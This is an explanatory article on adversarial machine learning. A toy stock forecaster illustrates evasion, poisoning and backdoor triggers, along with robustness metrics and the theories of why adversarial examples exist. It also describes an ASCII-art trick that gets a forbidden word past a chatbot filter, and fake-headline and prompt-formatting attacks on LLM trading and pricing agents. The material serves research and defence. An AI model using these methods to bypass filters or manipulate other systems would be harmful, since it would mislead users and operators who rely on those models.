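# How manipulated inputs change the accuracy and consistency of machine-learning predictions, with financial prediction as the main example

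## What does it mean to manipulate a model's input?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. A machine-learning model is a formula that a computer has fitted to past examples so that it can answer questions about new cases, such as whether an email is spam, a borrower will repay, or a share price will rise tomorrow. The model learns from data and takes data as input, so someone who can change that data can change the model's answers without breaking into any computer. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the standard classification of these attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,354 papers on the subject from 2021 to July 2024.

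Financial models make a good test case because so many of their inputs come from the public. Anyone with a brokerage account can place an order that nudges a price, and anyone can post about a company, so the people supplying the data may include someone who would profit from a wrong forecast.

### A model with three inputs

Take a model that forecasts whether one share will close higher tomorrow. It uses three features, the measured quantities that describe each case: today's return *r*, today's trading volume *v*, and the tone of the day's news *n*, which a separate program scores. Put all three on a common scale, where 0 is the usual value for this share and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results (the numbers are invented):

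z = 0.8r − 0.5v + 1.2n + 0.1

The three weights and the constant 0.1 are the model's parameters. A standard formula, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the score z into a probability of a rise. The model forecasts a rise when p is above one half, that is, when z is above zero. On a day with r = 0.5, v = 0.6 and n = 0.1, the score is 0.32 and the probability is 0.58, so the model narrowly forecasts a rise.

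Training sets the model's parameters. The developer collects several years of daily data, with three features for each day and a label that records what the price did next. A loss function assigns each forecast a penalty, or loss, which here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. For the day above, the loss is 0.55 if the price rises and 0.87 if it falls. The training program starts with arbitrary parameters and adjusts them in small steps to lower the average loss. When the loss stops falling, the developer freezes the parameters. The model then predicts by applying the formula to a new day's numbers.

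Training uses calculus to work out how the loss changes with each parameter while the data stay fixed. An attacker can use the same calculus to work out how the loss changes with each input value, this time keeping the parameters fixed. The list of those rates is the gradient. For this day, if the price does go on to rise, the gradient is −0.34 for the return, +0.21 for volume and −0.50 for news tone, so a lower return, higher volume or worse news would each increase the loss.

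Moving each feature by 0.2 in the direction that lowers the score changes the inputs to r = 0.3, v = 0.8 and n = −0.1. The score drops to −0.18 and the probability to 0.46, so the forecast changes to a fall. None of the three new values would look odd.

The change (−0.2, +0.2, −0.2) is a perturbation, and the cap of 0.2 on each feature is the perturbation budget. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within a budget, so that the model makes an error. In forecasting, nobody can tell whether a prediction is wrong until the outcome is known. That is one reason experimenters report a flip rate (how often the predicted class changes) as well as robust accuracy (how often the model stays correct under every change within the budget).

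### Before training or after it

The attack on that forecast was evasion, in which the attacker alters the input at prediction time and leaves the model unchanged. In poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies some of the past examples used for training, which changes the model's parameters. If enough of the altered examples pair positive news with falling prices, training might set the weight on news tone to 0.2 instead of the 1.2 it would have reached with unaltered data. The model then gives poor forecasts even on days when nobody has manipulated the input.

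An attacker who uses evasion has to alter each new input. Even a universal perturbation, a single fixed change that works on many different inputs, has to be added each time. Someone who poisons the training data can act once, perhaps months ahead, and the damage lasts until the developer retrains the model on clean data.

Many things other than manipulation can spoil a forecast, and they should be kept distinct from it. Suppose that measurement error shifts each of the three features by 0.2, up or down at random. Only one of the eight possible combinations of directions reverses this forecast, and an attacker picks that one every time. A developer who tested the model with random noise would see the forecast survive seven times in eight and might conclude that the model was fairly sturdy, but the test would reveal very little about how it performs against an attacker.

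An ordinary data error, such as a misplaced decimal point, can do more harm than an attack, but it tends to be easier to catch because nobody designed it to look normal. In a market shift, every input is accurate, but the relation between news and prices has changed since the years covered by the training data. Vassilev and colleagues leave such unintended failures out of their classification.

Intent is not always visible in the data. A pension fund that sells a large holding pushes down the day's return and may well flip the forecast. The data would look the same if a manipulator placed those orders to flip the forecast on purpose.

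### What the attacker wants, knows and can touch

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' objectives by the kind of security failure they cause. In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts the service for its users, for instance by poisoning so much training data that the model becomes useless. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the model produce the predictions the attacker wants. They also cover privacy attacks, which extract secrets from a model without changing its accuracy. Within evasion, they call an attack targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. If a model predicts only "rise" or "fall", the two are the same on any single day because there is only one wrong answer. They differ when a lender's model sorts applicants into five risk grades, since an applicant wants the best grade while a saboteur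 would accept any wrong one.

The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, the form of the model, its settings and, in an adaptive attack, any defence it has. Vassilev and colleagues admit that this is a very strong assumption, and researchers make it mainly to see how a system holds up in the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Attackers often get round this by training a stand-in model, called a surrogate, attacking it with full knowledge, and hoping that the perturbation transfers to the real target.

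Many cases fall between these two. An attacker may know which features a model uses without knowing the weights. Vassilev and colleagues single out finance as a field where this matters, because developers there usually compute features from raw data before training a model. The attack on the toy model above used only the *signs* of the three weights. Anyone who guessed that rising prices and good news raise the model's output, and that unusual volume lowers it, would have arrived at the same perturbation without seeing the parameters.

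Attacks also differ in the attacker's capability, meaning which data the attacker can change and by how much. If the attacker can change the news feature but not the two market features, with the same cap of 0.2, the score falls from 0.32 to 0.08 and the probability falls to 0.52, so the forecast does not flip. The attack fails because two of the three features are out of reach. Results for an attacker who can change every input freely may therefore not hold for one who can change only a few.

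In poisoning, an attacker's capability includes any control over the labels. Some attackers can choose the labels of the examples they plant. Others can alter only the features and must accept the labels someone else assigns, which is called clean-label poisoning. Price forecasting is closer to the second case, because the label is whatever the market did next, and few people can control that.

### How small is small?

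If *x* is the original input and *δ* is the perturbation, the altered input is *x* + *δ*. A budget has the form ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*, where ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the perturbation and *ε* is the limit. Researchers mostly use three measures of size. The last column of the table gives the smallest *ε* that would let an attacker flip the toy forecast under each measure.

| Measure | Definition | The change made above | Least needed to flip the forecast |
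|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any feature (ℓ∞) | max \|δᵢ\| | 0.2 | just over 0.13 |
| Euclidean length (ℓ2) | √(δ₁² + δ₂² + δ₃²) | 0.35 | just over 0.21 |
| Number of features changed (ℓ0) | count of δᵢ ≠ 0 | 3 | 1 (news tone, down by just over 0.27) |

Which attacks count as small depends on how the change to the input is measured. An ℓ∞ limit allows a slight change to every feature at once. An ℓ0 limit restricts how many features can change but not by how much, so experimenters often also cap the change to any one value. A claim that a model is "robust to a perturbation of 0.2" therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the measure and the units.

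These measures became standard through work on images, where they make reasonable sense. If no pixel in a photograph of a cat changes by more than a shade or two, a person still sees the same cat. Researchers therefore assume that a change within the limit leaves the correct answer the same.

That claim is weaker for prices. An attacker who pushes a share price down through real trades has changed what the model is meant to forecast, and tomorrow's correct answer may change too. The nearest equivalent of the image case is a corrupted data feed, where the model receives a false price but the market is unaffected. Everyone can see a price, and attackers are more often limited by the money needed to move it than by the need to hide the change, so a budget in dollars may describe the situation better than any of the three measures.

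Features also depend on one another. Raising today's closing price by 1% raises today's return by about one percentage point and a five-day average of closing prices by about 0.2%. A limit that treats each feature separately lets the attacker change the return without changing the average, a combination that no real set of prices could produce. Security researchers encountered the same problem with network traffic. Vassilev and colleagues describe two projects, one of them a framework called FENCE, whose developers found that attacks designed for image-like data produced infeasible examples once the features had to satisfy rules. One remedy is to search only among inputs that satisfy the rules. Another is to change the real object, such as the program file or the order sent to the exchange, and then recompute the features from it.

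Changes to text are harder to limit than changes to numbers. A word can't be changed by 0.2, and the number of changed words is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. Deleting "not" from "the company will not default" changes one word but reverses the meaning. A large edit can also leave the meaning intact. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack on chatbots that draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. Few of the characters are the same, but the meaning is identical, and the chatbot's filter misses it. A sensible budget for news text therefore needs both a limit on the number of edits and a check that a human reader would still take the same meaning from the text.

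People who attack systems for a living seem to pay little attention to ε. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring images, without any optimisation. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, some of them by people in masks. In a later case, US prosecutors described a man who used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment-benefit fraud. A wig is more than a small perturbation by any measure in the table. The formal limits don't describe what real attackers do, but they are still useful because they let researchers compare models on equal terms.

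### From spam filters to neural networks

Spam filtering was the first practical setting for manipulated inputs. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and separately Lowd and Meek, showed that adversarial examples existed for the linear classifiers in spam filters. These filters work much like the toy price model. They give each word a weight, add up the weights and block the message if the total is too high. A spammer can bring the total back down by adding innocent words to the message.

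Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion further back, to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, though that work studied learning from maliciously corrupted training examples, which is closer to poisoning. The first poisoning attacks on working security tools came in 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and in 2008, against spam filters.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) showed that deep neural networks for image classification were just as easy to fool as simple formulas. A neural network stacks many layers of weighted sums like z, with a simple non-linear step after each layer, and may have millions of parameters. This structure makes it far more accurate on images than a linear formula, but its gradient is no harder to get, because the procedure that trains the network can also calculate the gradient with respect to the input.

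Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", looked for the perturbation of least Euclidean length that would make the network assign the picture to a class of their choosing:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to the model giving *x* + *δ* the target class

For the toy price model, the answer to that problem is the 0.21 in the table. Biggio and colleagues independently reached a similar method in the same year, for models that separate malicious from harmless items. They pushed the model's "malicious" score as low as they could, looking for the most confident mistake instead of the smallest change. Both methods need white-box access. Later researchers applied the idea to speech, video, text and malware detection, and to the tables of numbers that financial models use.

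### The NIST classification

NIST has been trying to fix the vocabulary since October 2019, when Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, issued a first draft. It replaced that draft in 2023 and published an edition of the present series in January 2024. The finished edition of March 2025 first divides predictive systems, which output a class or a number, from generative ones, which produce text or images. It then places each attack by its stage, by the attacker's goal and knowledge, and by what the attacker must control. For predictive systems, the attacks that bear on accuracy look like this, with examples from the toy model added:

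| Attack | Stage | The attacker controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Prediction | The input | False posts lower today's news tone |
| Availability poisoning | Training | Part of the training data | Planted days spoil the forecasts in general |
| Targeted poisoning | Training | Part of the training data | The forecast goes wrong for a few chosen cases |
| Backdoor poisoning | Both | Part of the training data, and later the input | A rare phrase in the news always yields "rise" |
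| Model poisoning | Training | The parameters | A supplier tampers with a ready-made model |

Backdoors are the only attacks here that need access at both stages. During training, the attacker teaches the model a hidden association with a trigger, and must later put that trigger into an input to use the backdoor.

On 9 November 2026 NIST released a draft of the next edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Hamin (2026) and four others who wrote the 2025 edition. The draft still arranges attacks by type of learning method, stage, goal, capability and knowledge. NIST (2026) says its new focus is attacks on agentic systems, which are models that take actions rather than only return an answer, and the draft adds a separate index for those attacks. A program that reads headlines and places its own trades would presumably count as an agentic system, while the three-feature forecaster is still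 a plain predictive model.

NIST's draft uses "SI systems", short for "super intelligence", where earlier editions used "AI systems", but only the wording has changed. The change follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that replaces the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies still write AI. In NIST's current usage, "SI system" covers even a price forecaster with four parameters. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December 2026, and the 2025 report remains its settled account of evasion and poisoning until NIST publishes a final version.

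## How is the damage to accuracy and to consistency measured?

Manipulated inputs can damage a model's accuracy, its consistency or both. A forecast is accurate if it matches the outcome, as when the model forecasts a rise and the price rises. A model is consistent if it gives the same answer to inputs that differ only in irrelevant ways, whether or not that answer is right. A model that forecasts "up" every day is perfectly consistent, but it is wrong half the time if prices fall on half the days. Accuracy can also stay the same when many answers change. If manipulating the inputs to 1,000 forecasts makes 100 right answers wrong and 100 wrong answers right, accuracy is unchanged even though a fifth of the answers are different.

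### A thousand forecasts

Suppose a price rises on 500 of 1,000 days. A model predicts "up" on 500 days and is right on 670 days overall, so 335 of its "up" predictions and 335 of its "down" predictions are correct. An attacker then adds a perturbation that makes the model predict "up" every day. The model is now right only on the 500 days when the price rose, so its accuracy falls by 17 percentage points, from 67% to 50%.

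The attacker now controls all 1,000 answers and has flipped 500 of them. Accuracy understates this damage because the flips partly cancel out. Of the flipped answers, 335 went from right to wrong and 165 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 17 percentage points.

In the table, f(x) is the model's answer, y the outcome, δ the perturbation, ε the budget and t the answer the attacker wants. Each measure is the share of cases that meet its condition.

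| Measure | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | f(x) = y | 67% |
| Accuracy under this attack | f(x + δ) = y | 50% |
| Robust accuracy | f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | at most 33.5% |
| Flip rate | f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) | 50% |
| Targeted rate | f(x + δ) = t | 100% |

Robust accuracy is lower than accuracy under the attack because the budget also allows the attacker to do nothing. The model is right both with and without the push only on the 335 days when it correctly predicted a rise. If the attacker could also force the model to predict "down", robust accuracy would be zero.

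The targeted rate of 100% must be compared with a baseline of 50%, because the model already predicted "up" on half the days before the attack. An attack with a targeted rate of 55% would have achieved very little.

The drop in accuracy also depends on how accurate the model was before the attack. In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) reported that the share-price models they attacked had 66% to 68% accuracy on unmanipulated inputs, which is high for this kind of work. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) reported accuracy between 49.6% and 50.9% for nine designs. If a model is 50% accurate on data with as many rises as falls, forcing it to predict "up" every time leaves its accuracy unchanged, however many predictions flip.

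In a rising market, an attack that forces a model to predict "up" can raise its accuracy. Cheung (2026) tested a forecasting model on share prices from 2024 to 2026 in *When Directional Accuracy Lies*. At the longest horizon, the model was right 62.6% of the time, while a rule that always predicted "up" was right 70.4%. An attacker who forced the model to always predict "up" would therefore have raised its accuracy by 7.8 percentage points. To account for this, Cheung reports excess accuracy, which is the model's accuracy minus that of the always-up rule.

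### When a flip is not a fault

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of cases the model gets wrong with no attack. Boundary error is the share of cases it gets right with no attack, but which lie close enough to the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes, for the attacker to push them across. If forcing "up" is the worst the attacker can do, the total error under attack for the 1,000 days is 66.5%, made up of 33% natural error and 33.5% boundary error.

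They also built an example in which one of the two parts is zero and the other is 100%. The input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the correct answer alternates between "negative" and "positive" in stripes of width ε. A classifier that learns the stripes perfectly has a natural error of zero, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within ε of the next stripe. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error and a robust error of 50%.

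In this example, though, the correct answer changes when an input moves into the next stripe, so robust error counts the perfect classifier as wrong for correctly changing its prediction. Robust accuracy and flip rate can mislead in the same way when an attacker moves a price through real trades.

### Forecasts that are numbers

For a model that predicts a return instead of a direction, the usual measure is mean squared error under attack, the average of (f(x + δ) − y)². Like accuracy, it can stay the same even when an attack changes the predictions. For example, if the model forecasts a return of 1%, an attacker pushes the forecast to 3%, and the actual return is 2%, the squared error is the same before and after the attack.

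The ratio of output change to input change, |f(x + δ) − f(x)| / ‖δ‖, does capture the shift. In the three-feature model, changes of 0.2 per feature moved the score by 0.5, a ratio of 2.5. The largest ratio any perturbation can produce is the Lipschitz constant. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) multiplies this constant by the input budget to get a limit on how far the output can move. For the three-feature model that limit is 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the attacker cannot flip the prediction for any day whose score is more than 0.5 from zero.

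### Random changes as a control

An attack result means little without a comparison to random changes of the same size. If random changes flip just as many predictions, the model is unstable and the attacker's calculations did no extra damage.

Nehemya and colleagues ran this control on test sets with equal numbers of rises and falls. Their perturbation, designed to force a "rise" forecast, produced one in 90% to 94% of cases. Random perturbations of equal size changed the share of "rise" forecasts by no more than 2% on average, and the researchers concluded that noise does not affect the models' predictions.

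Their other measure does not support this. Across three groups of stocks, it was 16% to 18% for random noise and 40% to 44% for the designed perturbation. They define it as the share of inputs misclassified, but it must be a flip rate, the share of predictions that changed. The models were wrong about a third of the time on clean data, so an error rate of 16% would mean that random noise had halved their mistakes. As a flip rate, 16% means that noise changed about one answer in six, with the flips in each direction roughly cancelling out.

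### Why profit can move differently

Accuracy gives every forecast equal weight, while profit also depends on the size of each price change. *Directional Price Forecasting in the Continuous Intraday Market* (2025) gives the example of two correct forecasts on price changes of €1 and €2 and one wrong forecast on a change of €10. The forecaster is right two times in three but loses €7. On the German share index, the forecasting model *WaVeFuse* (2026) got the direction right 70.5% of the time but made money on only 46.6% of active trading days. It still earned a positive return because its winning and losing trades differed in size.

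An attacker can exploit this by targeting the days with the largest moves. Suppose the model that was right on 670 days gains or loses €20 on each of 20 days with large moves, and €1 on every other day. If it calls all 20 large moves correctly, it makes €720. If an attacker flips only those 20 forecasts, accuracy falls from 67% to 65%, but the profit becomes a loss of €80.

Profit is also noisy, so measuring damage to it requires a separate control. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied trading programs built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Agents with identical instruction templates ended up about $3,500 apart, so a smaller loss after an attack is not enough to show that the attack had an effect.

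### Equally accurate models that disagree

Predictions can be inconsistent even without an attacker. A developer who trains a model twice from different random starting points can get two equally accurate models whose predictions differ for some people. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that a patient's result may depend on the random seed, the number that sets the starting point.

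*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposes two measures of how consistent predictions are across similarly accurate models, called ambiguity and discrepancy. Both compare the most accurate model found with every model of the same type whose error rate is within a small tolerance of it. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one of those models. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions could change if the developer switched to one of them. On COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, a model only 1% less accurate than the best gave a different prediction for more than 17% of people. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44%.

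They also proved a limit:

discrepancy ≤ 2 × (error rate of the best model) + tolerance

Two models can disagree on a yes-or-no question only if one of them is wrong, so they cannot disagree more times than their combined number of errors. This limit is high for weak predictors. For example, two price models that are each wrong on 330 days out of 1,000 could disagree on as many as 660 days.

These are worst-case figures, because Marx and colleagues searched for the model whose predictions conflicted most. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that typical disagreement may be much lower, because it depends on how much the models' predictions overlap, not on how many such models exist. Typical disagreement can still be considerable. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) compared two models that score college applicants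 and found that they put 73.2% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, though neither model was more lenient overall. A difference of one tenth may not matter much. For scores like these, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) counts only changes of at least a chosen size.

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) comes closer to studying perturbations by defining "local discrepancy" as the average disagreement among good models over random points near a given input. A lender could use this measure to identify applicants whose predictions are sensitive to both the choice of model and small changes in the data.

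### Answers that change between runs

An LLM can give different answers to the same input. Developers usually let it pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most likely word, but *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) notes that rounding differences in the computation can still change the output, and that one different trade early in a run can alter everything after it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this numerical variation matters for words with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, but hardly at all for those near 0 or 1.

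Consistency varies widely between models. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) repeated financial tasks at temperature 0 and found that two small models gave consistent output every time, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did so only 12.5% of the time. Barton and colleagues replayed 280 recorded market situations three times each at temperature 0.6. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of trade in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. Claude's choices were still no better than the Qwen models', and all were about as good as chance.

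Anyone who attacks an LLM agent therefore has to run it repeatedly without the attack too. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, define the success rate of an attack on a trading agent as

(1/R) × (number of attacked runs whose decision differs from the unattacked decision)

with R = 10 runs. The unattacked decision comes from temperature 0 and the attacked runs use 0.1, so an ordinary wobble between runs would count as a success. It was probably small here, since some of their fake headlines scored 0%.

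Results can vary widely between runs with the same setup. *MANGO Arena* (2026) put LLM agents in charge of a simulated supply chain and reran the games with identical prompts, seeds and settings. In one game, a measure of how much a factory amplified swings in demand went from 6.9 to 113.4 on the rerun. A fire in the supply chain appeared to multiply the amplification sixfold in one round of games and to have almost no effect in the other, although technical failures affected some of the second round's comparison games. More reruns would help with this problem, but *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) points out that they add no new market history, so a hundred runs over the same month still provide evidence about only that month.

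### Formatting, order and commentary

An LLM's output can also depend on how the data is presented. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the separator between the examples in a prompt shifted accuracy by 30 points. In *Accept or Deny?* (2025), the way a loan record was written out as text influenced whether the model approved the loan.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measures the effect of prompt format as a model's accuracy under the best of five formats minus its accuracy under the worst. Averaged over seven tasks, this gap ranged from 0.024 for the least sensitive model to 0.763 for the most sensitive, Phi-4. Most of the gap came from answers that the scoring program could not read. Phi-4 kept wrapping its answers in extra formatting marks, and under one format only 2.8% of its answers were readable. Unreadable answers are a different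 fault from bad forecasts, though they would break a trading system just as surely.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) made the same objection to earlier work in *Flaw or Artifact?*. When they replaced rigid answer matching with a second LLM that judged the meaning of each answer, one model's accuracy on a science test became nearly constant across 12 prompts (the standard deviation fell from 0.28 to 0.005). Individual answers varied more than the average did. Human checkers gave the same verdict under all 12 prompts for only 73% of questions, and for 52% on the hardest test.

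Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, used this sensitivity as an attack. Their LLM agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market, and the attacker could change only how the market data was presented to one firm's agent: the number format, the order of the competitors, or an added line of commentary, such as a remark that demand was weakening. The agents already had the exact demand figures, so the commentary gave them no new information. Lee and Park scored the results on an index where 0 is normal competitive profits and 1 is monopoly profits. The remark about demand lowered the index by 2.76 for the small model Llama-8B, and also lowered it for the three commercial models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier. For Llama-8B, reformatting the numbers raised the index by 1.28 on average, and reordering the competitors raised it by 0.99.

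A good control supports the commentary result. In a separate set of runs, neutral sentences in the same position lowered Llama-8B's index by 0.74, compared with 3.88 for the remark about demand. The formatting and ordering results are less reliable. Some number formats showed more or fewer decimal places, so the information was not exactly the same. Even without an attack, Llama-8B's index differed by almost 2 between the main runs (−1.19) and the control runs (+0.79), which is more than either the formatting or the ordering effect.

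## Why can a small change to the input move the prediction so far?

Many tiny changes to a model's inputs can add up to a large change in its output if each one pushes the output in the harmful direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed this as the main reason adversarial examples exist. They argued that deep networks are too linear, whereas earlier speculation had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity. Researchers have since offered at least five other explanations, most of them compatible with this one.

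### Small changes that add up

Suppose the forecaster uses 1,000 features instead of three, each with a weight of +0.05 or −0.05. An attacker changes every feature by 0.02, a fiftieth of a standard deviation, moving it down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, so the 1,000 changes together lower it by 1.0. A score of 0.5 becomes −0.5, and the probability of a rise falls from 62% to 38%.

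If the direction of each change is random, most of the effects cancel. The score then typically moves by 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03, and the probability by less than one percentage point. In general, with *n* features, weights of size *m* and a cap of *ε* on each change, aligned changes move the score by *εmn* and random ones by about *εm*√*n*. An attacker who aligns the changes can therefore move the score about √*n* times as far as random noise would, which is about 32 times as far for this model.

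Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s in images of 784 pixels. Changing each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A quarter of the full range is not a tiny change, but nearly every pixel is either ink or blank, and people can still read the altered digits.

The argument extends to deep networks because designers build them from units that behave linearly over wide ranges, which makes them easier to train. One such network, classifying all ten digits, misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A less linear network, which responds only near patterns it has learned, misclassified 55.4%, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%.

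Linearity may also explain why attacks transfer from one model to another. Models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so the same perturbation moves their predictions in a similar direction. When the deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they assigned it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) raises the main objection to this argument. Many networks consist of a huge number of linear pieces joined together. If the argument held exactly, an image and its altered version would lie in the same piece, but in practice the path between them crosses many pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. Small changes can still add up across pieces if the slopes in successive pieces point roughly the same way, but that alignment would need its own explanation.

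### Signals that are real but fragile

Goodfellow and colleagues took a model's weights as given. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that training makes a model rely on the patterns an attacker exploits because those patterns predict the right answer.

They define a feature as any function *f* of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and write the two possible labels as *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is useful if the average of *y*·*f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed to each input. A non-robust feature is useful on clean data but not under attack. Ordinary training favors any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not it is robust.

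Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For each training picture they chose a new class at random, so a dog might be assigned the class "cat". They then changed the picture too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and relabelled it "cat". To a person, the resulting pictures look normal but wrongly labelled. A new network trained only on these pictures nevertheless classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. Since almost nothing except the perturbations connected the pictures to their new labels, the perturbations towards "cat" must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

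The labels could still have been slightly correlated with the visible content by chance. Ilyas and colleagues therefore ran a harder version, in which every dog was labelled "cat" and each other class was also given one fixed wrong label. A network that learned from the visible animal would misclassify real dogs. Accuracy on the unaltered test pictures was still 43.7%.

Later work supports this result. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applied the relabelling method to five sets of medical and biological images and found fragile features there too.

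It does not cover every attack, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged. To measure how many it misses, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the network they were attacking, each from a different random starting point. A perturbation that alters a real pattern in the data should also move the copies' predictions, so they counted a perturbation as exploiting a quirk of the original network if it moved those predictions less than a tenth as far as a genuine change of class would.

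| Largest change per colour value | Successful attacks that barely moved the copies |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

So an attacker who can make only very small changes to the input mostly finds quirks, and one who can make larger changes mostly exploits real patterns. Attacks that rely on quirks are also easier to undo. In a separate test, small random crops, rotations and colour shifts restored the right answer 86% of the time when the perturbations were designed not to affect the copies, and less than 5% of the time for ordinary attacks.

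Another objection is that fragile features are useful only to models that learn from labelled examples, which would make them shortcuts for one kind of training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argued this after looking at the features across different training methods, according to the summary in *Natural Jammers* (2026). The objection matters for a general theory of vision, but much less for a price forecaster or a fraud detector that learns from labels.

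### The geometry of many dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, looked for a cause that doesn't depend on how a model works. They invented a task where the correct answer is always known: telling whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3 with the same centre. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. But when they searched the inner sphere for errors, starting from random points, they found them at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

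They proved that *any* model with some error on this task has errors nearby. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √*n*

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and *n* is the number of dimensions. For a model that is 99% accurate, this comes to 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.52 in 20. The reason is that in many dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to whichever equator one draws. Errors do least harm when they all sit in one cap around a pole, but even then the cap has to reach almost to the equator to cover 1% of the surface.

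This geometric explanation fits real images less well. A network that misclassified 0.7% of handwritten digits had an average distance of 1.3 from a digit to the nearest error. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors that covered 1% of the digits at an average distance of 6.59, so geometry did not require the network to be as fragile as it was.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to other data. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and any class to which the model assigns no more than half of all possible images, they proved that a random member of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance *ε*, with probability at least

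1 − *U* · exp(−2π*ε*²) / (2π*ε*)

Here *U* measures how tightly the class is concentrated. If its images were spread evenly over all possible pixel values, *U* would be 1, and a change of length 1 would be enough for 99.97% of them. Real images are far more concentrated, and the guarantee becomes meaningless if *U* is large enough.

They also showed that more dimensions do not by themselves make a classifier easier to fool. Replacing each pixel of a digit with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels quadruples the number of dimensions. It also doubles the length of both the image and the perturbation needed to fool the best possible classifier, so their ratio stays the same. When they compared enlarged digits (3,136 dimensions) with CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072), the photographs were much easier to attack, which they attributed to the photographs' greater variety.

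*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates the dimension of the region of inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the region had about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural images of one class vary in only 10 to 20. A region that fills nearly all of the space is close to every image, so a small change can move an image into it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions had higher robust accuracy, which fits this explanation. This correlation doesn't show that smaller regions make a network robust, because the training that makes it robust may also shrink the regions.

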